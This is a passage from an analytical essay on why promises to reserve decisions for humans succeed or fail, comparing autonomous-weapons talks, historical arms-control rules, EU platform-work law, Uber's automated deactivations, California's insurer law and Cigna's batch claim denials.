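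Armed forces have more to gain from autonomy in ordinary weapons. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot shortly before impact, and without a link no human can stay in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Armed forces have shown similar demand for software that only advises, such as the Maven targeting system.

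A Ukrainian pilot usually picks the target before the software takes over, so a rule that a human must approve each target would give up little of the advantage in these figures, while a rule that a human must keep control until impact would give up nearly all of it. The figures therefore do not quite show that armed forces want to remove the human decision. How much a government gives up by promising to keep a decision for humans depends on what the promise requires, so nobody can measure its interest in the promise until that is settled.

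Governments also value the freedom to change their minds. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in such a use but would not let a supplier restrict what it could lawfully do, and it then declared the company a supply chain risk. If the Pentagon meant what it said, it refused to rule out something it did not want. The simplest version of the interest explanation doesn't predict that refusal. A more careful version does, because nobody knows what an army will want in five years, but it must also explain why the same uncertainty did not prevent the nuclear promise.

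### Too many explanations for three domains

Besides the parties' interests, possible alternative explanations for the outcomes include the number of parties, the voting rule, existing norms and the visibility of a breach.

| Possible cause | Use of nuclear weapons (Lima) | Use of lethal force (Geneva) | Court rulings (France, 1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties would give up | Little that they wanted in 2024 | Weapons that some of them make, use or sell | A tool that nobody had |
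| How many had to agree | 2 | 128 | One legislature |
| Could a single party block it? | Yes | Yes | No, a majority was enough |
| Did people already behave this way? | Yes, leaders gave the orders | Only partly, since weapons like the Harpy already chose targets | Yes, judges gave the rulings |
| Would others notice a breach? | Probably not | Seldom | Partly, since a profile might appear in the file |
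| Is the decision discrete? | Yes, apart from its inputs | Several discrete acts, with no agreement on which one counts | On paper |
| Result | A non-binding sentence | No commitment | Binding law |

Nuclear weapons and courts resemble each other and differ from lethal force on four of these causes: what the parties would give up, how many had to agree, existing practice and discreteness. Anyone who favours one of the four can therefore cite all three domains in support. In no domain would the parties give up a lot over a discrete decision, or little over a gradual one, so the comparison can't show whether discreteness or the parties' interests explain the outcomes, however carefully someone rates the cases.

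The other two causes, the veto and visibility, explain the outcomes less well. Biden or Xi could have blocked the Lima sentence as easily as Russia blocked negotiations in Geneva, so a veto does not by itself prevent agreement. It matters because 128 parties are more likely than two to include one that objects. Visibility seems to have had little to do with adoption. An adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command and control, as Scharre and Lamberth point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), but the leaders made their promise anyway. Visibility should matter more for whether either of them keeps it.

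Existing practice usually gets too little attention. Under both the nuclear and court promises, people would keep doing what they already did, which is easier than stopping. But the effect of existing practice is hard to separate from that of the parties' interests, because people who have never had a machine don't usually depend on it.

Comparisons within a single domain help only a little. On resolution 80/23, the sponsors changed along with the scope, and the evidence for the Shenzhen agreement comes from one American official. The history of arms control includes cases in which the clarity of a rule did not track how much the parties gave up by accepting it. Those rules limit which weapons people may use or how they may use them, but they don't address whether a human must decide, so these cases can test the reasoning behind the hypothesis but not the hypothesis itself.

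### Submarines and merchant ships

By long custom, a warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning but had to stop and search a merchant ship, and could sink it only after providing for the crew's safety. Governments confirmed in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 that submarines had to follow the same rule.

The decision this rule governed is among the most discrete in war. A single captain orders a torpedo fired at a particular ship, the log records the time, and survivors can often say whether they were warned. The promise was broken anyway, which suggests that discreteness alone isn't enough to make people keep one.

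Following the rule also put submarines at a severe disadvantage. A submarine's only protection is hiding, which it loses when it surfaces to give a warning, and it has no room for a merchant ship's crew. During the First World War, Britain increased the danger by arming its merchant ships and instructing them to ram or fire on submarines. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rule. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that sailed unlit near the British Isles, or that used their radios when stopped. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

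The penalty for breaking the rule shrank as more navies broke it. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the law of submarine warfare, but it did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Admiral Chester Nimitz had testified that the US Navy fought the same way.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro used this case in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) to test whether stronger norms did more to restrain states in the Second World War. He compared the rules on submarines, bombing civilians and poison gas, judging how specific each rule was, how long it had lasted and survived challenges, and how widely governments accepted it. By these measures, the submarine rules were stronger than the vague and disputed rules on bombing. Yet they collapsed almost at once, while Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities for months.

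Legro found that adherence depended mostly on the culture of each country's armed forces, meaning their settled beliefs about how to fight, and not simply on the country's interests. The British navy prized battleships and had given little thought to using submarines against trade, so it was slower to abandon the rules than the German navy, whose submariners had planned for such a campaign. An outsider adding up military advantages might have missed this. Legro's finding suggests that what a government wants depends partly on which part of the armed forces one asks, and that a service that has built its plans around autonomous weapons will think it has more to lose by giving them up than its government's strategic position would imply.

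Scharre and Lamberth instead think the rule failed because it lacked a simple line comparable to "no gas". It allowed submarines to attack some ships in some circumstances, whereas governments could have limited them to attacking warships or banned them altogether. The rule was specific but not simple, so its failure does not settle whether clarity helps.

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Britain, which depended on merchant shipping, proposed a simpler rule, a complete ban on submarines. France and others refused, saying that the problem was how navies used submarines. The governments that wanted submarines chose complicated rules on their use over a simple ban, so it is hard to blame the result on the complexity.

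### Lasers and declarations

In October 1995 the parties to the CCW banned laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies have largely followed the protocol, which defines blindness by a threshold of visual acuity.

The ban was clear, but it also required armies to give up little. They could still use lasers for range-finding and guidance, and Scharre and Lamberth note that the ban permits "dazzlers", which blind a person only temporarily and so achieve much the same effect in battle. Armies did lose something, since the United States cancelled a laser programme that October and a Chinese company had recently exhibited a portable blinding laser, but no army had organised its operations around such a weapon.

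The laser ban also weakens the view that the consensus rule explains the failure in Geneva, because the ban passed in the same forum under the same rule. Consensus makes it easy for a state to stop an agreement, but the rule only has this effect when some state is unwilling to agree.

Declarations on military AI are the opposite, vague and undemanding. In February 2023 the US State Department published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than fifty governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It covers almost everything an army might do with AI, and its measures include appropriate care and oversight by senior officials. The agreement claim implies that such a broad subject should be hard to agree on, but governments joined readily because they did not have to give up anything in particular.

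The State Department's first version contained one fairly concrete promise, the 2022 "informing and executing" pledge on nuclear weapons. The version that other governments endorsed from November 2023 left it out. This shows that drafters seeking many signatures may drop a specific promise, even one about launching nuclear weapons. The endorsing governments may not have objected to the pledge, since most of them have no nuclear weapons for it to restrict.

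| Case | Clear enough to break? | Costly to keep? | Adopted? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules, 1936 | Yes | Very, in wartime | Yes | No |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Largely |
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Barely | Hardly | By more than fifty governments | Hard to say what would count as a breach |
| Autonomous weapons treaty | The weapon, fairly well; the human's role, no | Yes, for several major powers | No | Nothing to keep |

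The burden of compliance explains the last column better than clarity does, since the two clear rules fared so differently. It explains adoption less well, because navies accepted the submarine rules even though complying would prove extremely burdensome. They signed in peacetime, when the burden lay in the future. Interests can therefore explain adoption only if governments already feel the burden when they sign. That is true of autonomous weapons in 2026, with drones in daily use, but it may not have been true in 2014, when the talks began.

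### Restraint that cost something

Armies sometimes give up useful weapons, so interests don't explain everything. Bullets that expand in the body are better at stopping a person than ordinary ones and less likely to pass through and hit a bystander, which is why many police forces use them. Governments banned them from war in 1899. Armies have mostly complied since, although the United States rejects the view that the ban binds everyone and has used such bullets in hostage rescues.

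The best evidence that clarity matters comes from comparing poison gas with the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth argue that Britain and Germany feared both and wanted mutual restraint on both. "No gas" was a simple rule. The limits on bombing allowed attacks on factories, railways and ports. Nearly all of these were in or near cities, and bombers of the time missed their targets by miles. On 24 August 1940 several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, Hitler promised to eradicate British cities, and each government believed it was only retaliating.

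No such accident happened with gas, partly because leaders kept it in central stockpiles and did not let officers at the front decide whether to use it. To start gas warfare, someone at the top had to release the stocks, and neither government could mistake that for an accident. With bombing, any of thousands of pilots could break the limit through a navigational error. The gas ban is therefore better support for the idea that a single, identifiable decision helps than it seems if one considers only the many officers who might have wanted to use gas.

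Legro's study casts doubt on whether the wish for restraint was equal for gas and bombing. The Royal Air Force had built its war plan around long-range bombing, whereas no major service had done the same with gas. Britain may therefore have given up less by forgoing gas than it would have by forgoing bombing, in which case the comparison again contains two differences. Fear of retaliation complicates the comparison further, since Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale but did not use it against armies that could retaliate with gas.

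### Larger samples

Comparing many cases might make it possible to separate causes that can't be separated in a few. Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They conclude that success depends on how desirable and how feasible a limit is. Desirability is chiefly a matter of the weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horror. Feasibility depends on how clear the limit is, whether states can comply in practice, whether they can check on others, and how many have to cooperate.

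In the review, military value has the most influence on whether states want a limit, which favours the interest explanation. Clarity matters too, and complete bans did better than rules permitting a weapon in some circumstances. One exception is the American and Soviet missile treaties, which worked despite very complicated rules. The review attributes this to there being only two parties and to the rules applying in peacetime. Another exception, the naval treaty of 1922, fixed warship tonnage for Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. That ratio was an arbitrary place to stop, yet limits of this kind lasted 14 years, probably because battleships are so hard to hide.

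The review also finds that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether states keep it. So the third stage of success, legal force, may contribute less to the fourth than treaty campaigners hope, at least between governments. But the review has an obvious weakness as evidence about causes, because its two authors chose the criteria after studying the history and judged clarity and military value knowing which agreements had held.

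In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe listed every type of weapon or weapon platform that states have armed themselves with in the modern era, 24 technologies in all. They split the technologies that changed over time into separate episodes, which brought the total to 29. They rated each episode on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

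They argue that if a military satellite looks like a civilian one, other states need to inspect it closely to catch cheating. But if an army uses satellites in everything it does, close inspection also reveals other secrets. A technology that is both hard to distinguish from its civilian version and highly integrated into military operations falls into what they call the dead zone, where any inspection thorough enough to make a treaty worthwhile would reveal too much for states to accept.

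Of the five episodes in the dead zone, four produced no arms control agreement (cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, and space technology since 1970). The fifth, biological weapons, produced a treaty with no verification system. By the paper's own assessment, 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The raters applied a published codebook, but they already knew the outcomes of cases such as submarines and nuclear weapons, which could have influenced their ratings.

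Their most useful case for this question is the attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons. Both superpowers saw dangers in an arms race in space, but talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In June 1979, while the early talks were making no progress, the same two governments signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles. The rivalry was the same, but missiles had become easy to tell from civilian rockets, whereas a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets repeatedly asked to put the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

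In 1977, American officials had already concluded among themselves that compliance would be extremely difficult to verify. Because they were not saying this to Moscow, they probably meant it. This suggests that complaints about unclear boundaries are not always an excuse, though it does not prove that either side would have signed a verifiable ban.

By the same reasoning, Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to fail. But AI was not among their 24 technologies, because they left out anything that only improves other weapons, as electricity does. They acknowledge that states often have little to gain from mutual restraint on such technologies, so states' interests may explain the lack of treaties about them. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about biological weapons. Quarrels over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls also sank the talks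 on verification, and the nature of the technology made those quarrels harder to settle.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to regulate how others behave with AI than what they possess, since the effects of behaviour are often visible. A promise to reserve a decision for humans does regulate behaviour, but visible effects hardly help to verify it, because a destroyed lorry looks the same whether a person or a program chose it as the target.

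### Vague by choice

The parties to a negotiation help determine how clear a boundary is, which the comparison so far has not considered. A government that expects to gain from autonomous weapons has a reason to prefer loose wording, because it makes a breach harder to recognise. The human role may then be hard to define because some governments are unwilling to be bound. If so, somebody comparing discrete decisions with gradual ones would find that discreteness and success go together, but would mistake the unclear boundary for the cause of governments' unwillingness when it was a result.

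The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions shows that willing governments can agree on a difficult boundary. A cluster munition scatters smaller bombs over an area, and some governments wanted to keep newer versions that they considered less dangerous to civilians. The treaty exempts a weapon only if it carries fewer than ten smaller bombs and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and to deactivate itself. Governments took about fifteen months to agree on the treaty, including this test. The United States, Russia and China did not take part, so the drafters did not have to satisfy the countries with the most to lose.

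Diplomats use vague words when they are unwilling to commit, but also when they badly want an agreement and a sharper text would expose a disagreement and end the talks. Both motives may have contributed to the phrase "control and human judgment" in the September 2026 text, since Austria, which wanted a treaty, and Turkey, which did not, could both accept it. Readers therefore can't tell from a vague text alone which of its supporters wanted it vague.

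Some evidence could distinguish an honest difficulty from a chosen one.

| What to look for | If the boundary is the real obstacle | If vagueness serves the parties | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody offers a sharper wording | Objectors accept it or improve it | They find another objection | Every party accepted a definition of the weapon in September 2026, and Russia still refused to negotiate |
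| A government writes rules for its own forces | They are as vague as its diplomacy | They are much sharper | Mixed: the US directive defines the weapon well but asks only for "appropriate" human judgement |
| Archives open | Officials worried in private about definitions | Officials worried about losing the weapon | None yet for autonomous weapons |
| The weapon becomes less useful | Talks stay stuck | Objections fade | Has not happened |

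The events of 2026 suggest that vagueness was a deliberate choice in Russia's case, and Russia was open about its opposition. The American directive is harder to interpret. It requires only "appropriate" judgement from the government's own officers. The government may be protecting its freedom of action at home as well as abroad, or it may sincerely believe that nobody can specify in advance how much judgement is right for every weapon.

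The Phalanx gun, which has defended warships against missiles since 1980, helps to distinguish the effect of interests from the effect of discreteness. Before such guns, an officer gave the order to fire at a particular moment, which is about as discrete as a decision can be. Governments automated that decision once the advantage was large enough. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, so in automatic mode the gun detects, tracks and shoots by itself. Navies adopted it widely, and the American directive exempts supervised defences of this type from the special review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

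That is some evidence for the interest explanation, although shooting down a missile is also unusually easy to approve of. It is much harder to find the opposite case, a promise about a gradual decision that nobody wants to automate, because people rarely demand promises about things no one is threatening to do.

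## Can lawmakers create a clear decision point, and does human judgement survive there?

American officials made the order to use nuclear weapons one person's act only after the first two bombs had been dropped. Legislators can do something similar with any process that has many steps by choosing one step and requiring a human to perform it. Whether a decision is a single, identifiable act would then depend partly on the law, and a well-drafted provision might be enough to reserve for humans a decision that looks too gradual. Two recent laws try this, one for people who work through apps and one for patients whose insurers refuse to pay.

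### Switching off a driver

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use software to assign these workers jobs, set their pay and sometimes bar them from the app, which can end their income overnight. Under the Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being".

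The sentence leaves out "solely", the word that weakened earlier European rules on automated decisions. It has no exception for workers who agree to automated decisions, and it covers the self-employed as well as employees. Software can still do most of the work that leads up to the decision.

| Step | May software do it? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Offering jobs and setting pay | Yes | Disclose the main factors and explain individual decisions |
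| Rating workers and flagging suspected fraud | Yes | Avoid data on emotions and private conversations, and not try to predict union activity |
| Recommending a suspension | Yes | Disclose the possible grounds |
| Suspending or closing the account | No | Have a human decide, and give written reasons by the day it takes effect |
| Answering a request for review | Not specified | Reply in writing within two weeks, and correct a decision that broke the worker's rights |

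Besides requiring a human to sign off on decisions, the directive requires companies to employ enough people to oversee their systems, train them, let them override the software and protect them from dismissal for doing so. But the article containing these rules is about staff who oversee and evaluate the systems, and it does not expressly give the same protection to whoever closes the accounts.

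The boundary problem also remains. According to the directive's preamble, "restricting" an account includes limiting a worker's access to assignments, yet software is still allowed to allocate assignments. If a driver's rating falls and the software offers her half as many rides, the company and her lawyer will disagree about whether this is allocation or restriction. By gradually reducing a worker's assignments, a company can get much the same result as a suspension without a single, clear event.

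National data protection authorities will enforce these rules, with fines up to the GDPR's maximum of 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. But each country must first write the directive into its own law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported that only four of the 27 countries had done so by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before the deadline, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, points to Lithuania as the fourth. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.

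This delay is poor evidence about reserving decisions for humans, because the same directive also presumes that people whose work a platform controls are its employees. That presumption could cost the companies far more than a few human reviewers would, and any dispute over it delays the whole directive.

### Two reviewers in Amsterdam

The directive has hardly begun to apply, so the best guide to its effect is Uber's case under the GDPR, which already restricted decisions based solely on automated processing. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's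 *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

Deactivating a driver is a discrete act, yet a company automated it for years under a law that restricted such automation. As with the Phalanx gun, the saving from automation outweighed the value of a clear decision point. That clarity did help the regulators, who found what CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) calls a "complete absence of human intervention", but the fine came six years after the French drivers first complained.

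The question is harder when somebody did sign off on the decision. Four drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud sued Uber in Amsterdam. Uber answered that its software had made only the first assessment, and that two members of its risk team had taken the final step under internal instructions to consider other facts as well. On 4 April 2023 the appeal court rejected this defence for three of the four, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers. The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers. Uber won on the fourth driver because somebody had interviewed him before closing his account.

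The judges were thus willing to ask whether a human had decided anything, and they looked for evidence of real consideration. A company could learn to create that evidence without the consideration, for example by interviewing every driver for three minutes and then doing what the software recommended.

Such interviews might still be worth having. In a survey of platform workers in Texas that Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. If these self-reports are even roughly right, a human who checked carefully could often have found a mistake.

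### Refusing to pay for treatment

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Under *California SB 1120* (2024), the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025, software may not "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity (quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, 2024). Only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

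Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024) point out in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* that insurers may still use software in their reviews. The software can gather records, compare them with guidelines and suggest an answer, provided that it uses the individual patient's information and not only group statistics. It can apparently also approve a request with no clinician involved, since the ban lists only denying, delaying and modifying, though a strict reader could object that an approval is also a determination of medical necessity. Treating approvals differently is sensible, because a patient has little reason to mind an automated approval.

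Insurers must disclose how they use such tools and allow them to be inspected, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime (California Legislature, 2025). The statute doesn't apply to plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, because federal law governs those plans. They cover more than half of the Americans insured through a job.

Evidence that SB 1120 has changed anything is hard to find. Insurers denied about a quarter of all claims in California in the year before the law took effect, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). That figure covers denials of every kind, so a later fall would not show that clinicians had started overruling software. The principle was also not new, since many states already required an insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the company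 rejected it on medical grounds. SB 1120 mostly clarified that using software did not excuse insurers from that duty.

### The bill that failed

On 13 October 2025, a year after signing SB 1120, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which had a weaker requirement for human decision-making. According to the National Law Review, the bill would have stopped Californian employers from relying "solely" on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Both chambers had passed it in September.

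HR Dive reports that Newsom objected to the bill's "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and said it failed to address misuse directly. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers would have had to disclose virtually any automated decision system, including basic scheduling software. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) reports that Newsom also called the restrictions on using such tools "overly broad" and thought forthcoming privacy rules already covered part of the subject. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2025), welcomed the veto of what it called a "sweeping approach".

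SB 7 centred on a discrete act, and nobody in this argument said it was hard to tell when an employer dismisses someone. According to the governor, the bill failed because of what surrounded that act. He singled out the duties that reached beyond the final decision, which in a way fits the agreement claim.

The parties' interests could explain the bills' different outcomes just as well. SB 1120 restricted one heavily regulated industry that already employed doctors to make the decisions the bill reserved for them, and the California Medical Association, whose members would keep that work, supported it. SB 7 would have applied to employers throughout the state, with civil penalties. A bill containing only the rule on discipline and dismissal would help to separate the two explanations, because Newsom's signing it would suggest that the extra duties were the problem.

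### Ten thousand signatures a month

When a law reserves an act for a human, that person often has to perform it many times a day, for an employer who may want only the signature. American mortgage lenders provide an example that didn't involve AI.

In nearly half of the American states, a lender normally has to go to court to take a borrower's house. To win without a trial, it files an affidavit, a sworn statement in which someone who knows the records confirms the debt. Signing an affidavit has most of the features of a single, identifiable act, because a named person is supposed to sign on a recorded date in front of a notary. In 2009 and 2010, homeowners' lawyers questioned Jeffrey Stephan, who signed affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. He testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which left about a minute for each if he did nothing else at work. He had not checked most of the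 facts he swore to, and the notary was often not in the room.

The press called this robo-signing, though people did the signing. At DocX, a company that prepared mortgage papers, employees signed other employees' names because that was even faster, and the company's founder went to prison.

Several large lenders suspended foreclosures in the autumn of 2010. In February 2012 the five biggest mortgage servicers reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which also covered other abuses. The servicers agreed that anyone signing an affidavit would first personally review the facts in it, and that they would not pay staff in ways that encouraged haste. An independent monitor then tested samples of their work. The settlement kept the requirement for a person to sign and added rules about what had to happen before signing.

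Most of the borrowers were behind on their payments, so careful signers would have confirmed most of the affidavits. That was the lenders' best defence. It also kept anyone from noticing sooner, because a signature given without checking the file looks the same as a careful one when the file is correct.

### 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a faster version at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject it without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to process 50 claims at a time. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022,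 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the same period.

One of the rejected bills was for a $350 blood test, which had found the vitamin D deficiency that the patient's doctor suspected. The patient, a physician, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test.

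Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said that PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that it let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

Handling a denial properly could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small bills. As long as doctors really reviewed claims, that expense protected patients even when a doctor's judgement was poor. Cigna avoided the expense by having doctors sign denials in batches. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it used to pay, and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. In terms of the earlier model, Cigna had a steady gain and little chance of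 anybody recognising a breach.

Doctors doing slower reviews at Cigna were also under pressure to work fast. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, told Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that her managers cared more about speed than accuracy. She kept finding mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. One file listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Her managers told her to work faster and put her on an improvement plan. According to a copy of the article that PNHP reposted, the time allowed for approving a treatment in advance was four minutes on Cigna's dashboards in early 2022.

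Day's files are close to the test with planted errors, except that their errors were real. A human with enough time and stubbornness did catch the mistakes, so the task still allowed for human judgement. Judges in Kentucky, who followed their risk scores less over time, also had a few minutes per case, but they heard from both sides and had no manager timing them. The judges' greater independence probably matters more than any difference in how discrete the decisions were, since a bail order and a denial letter are about equally discrete.

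The GMAC and Cigna scandals count against the keeping claim, but two cases can't show how often reserved acts become empty. Both are known because something went wrong, whereas cases where a clinician reads the file go unreported.

The two cases also give some support for making the decision a single, identifiable act. Lawyers could question Stephan because his name was on the affidavits. Reporters could calculate the 1.2 seconds because a computer can time the signing of a denial. If the same judgement had been spread over ten people and six weeks, its disappearance would have been much harder to prove. But the proof about Cigna came only after it had been using its system for more than a decade.

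The consequences have come even more slowly. Patients sued in July 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue in an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courthouse News reports that the surviving claims depend on Cigna's own terms, which required a medical director to judge whether care was necessary. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits as inadequately argued but allowed the patients to try again. Cigna (2025) then denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In August 2026 the parties were still gathering evidence and agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to ask for more time. SB 1120 avoids the dispute over what counts as an algorithm by covering any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool".

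### A line in a contract

A supplier can also write a reservation into its terms of sale. Anthropic was trying to do this when it came into conflict with the Pentagon in February 2026. The company had won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It wanted to exclude the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to permit any lawful use. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company then went to court.

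The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits on fully autonomous weapons, though it said it did not want to use AI that way anyway. The meaning of "fully autonomous" was not the main dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets, which is close to the Red Cross's critical functions. He opposed such weapons only while AI models were too unreliable for them.

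Wording did matter towards the end of the negotiations. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's last offer included legal phrases that would let the Pentagon set the safeguards aside. The reported OpenAI contract ties its limit on autonomous weapons partly to the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. So the Pentagon accepted a limit on the same subject, as long as it could change that limit itself.

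A contract is also a weak way to secure such a promise, because the customer can change suppliers and a supplier may not be able to see what happens on a secret network.

Some members of Congress want the limit written into law. A 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have denied federal money for using an autonomous system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for one. Congress did not enact it, and the defence act for 2025 contains only a statement of policy. Even though a launch is the most discrete decision of all and only one legislature was involved, no binding law resulted. The bill did, however, also cover targeting, which comes before the launch.

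In March 2026, after the Anthropic dispute, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would require human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills, and forbid the use of AI to launch a nuclear weapon or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Because the same legislators would consider lethal force and nuclear launch in the same bill, it could become a fairer comparison than Lima and Geneva. If Congress kept the nuclear clause but dropped or weakened the autonomous weapons clause, that would give some support to the agreement claim, but also to the view that armed forces have more use for autonomous drones than for AI control of nuclear launch.

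### What each way of drafting costs

Legislators who want to reserve a decision have three main options, and Cigna's system is a good case to try them on.

| What the law does | Example | Would PxDx have complied? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves the final act | Virginia's statute on criminal justice | Yes on a literal reading, since a doctor signed | People can obey it without thinking |
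| Reserves named functions | SB 1120's duty to consider the patient's history | No, if nobody opened the file | Staff time, and a list that goes out of date |
| Treats a decisive input as the decision | The EU court's SCHUFA ruling | Probably not, if doctors hardly ever departed from the list | Nobody can be sure in advance what is lawful |

Reserving the final act for a human is the least burdensome option for everyone, which is largely why lawmakers pass it. It suits rare decisions made by people who are free to refuse. In a claims department that handles thousands of cases a day, it mainly creates a job signing decisions, with little room for judgement.

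Naming the functions is harder at every stage. Legislators must know the process well enough to pick the steps that matter, and opponents can call the result too broad, as they did with SB 7. The list also goes out of date. A clinician in California must consider the patient's medical history, but if software summarizes 300 pages in one and the clinician reads only that page, a court will have to decide whether the clinician has considered the history.

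Treating a decisive input as the decision is the best defence against an empty signature, because the law then applies to whatever settles the outcome, regardless of who signs. The drawback is uncertainty. As with SCHUFA's scores, the same list could be lawful at one insurer and unlawful at another, depending on whether it settles the outcome there. This approach also needs a judge who can order a company to hand over its records. No such judge exists for a nuclear launch, and one rarely exists for an air strike.

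Lawmakers can combine these approaches, as the EU partly did by reserving suspension decisions for humans, requiring written reasons and banning some inputs. The most useful addition would probably be a duty to record how long each human decision took and how often the human overruled the software, with inspectors inserting a few faulty files as a test. Decision times take almost no effort to collect. Cigna was already sending its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.
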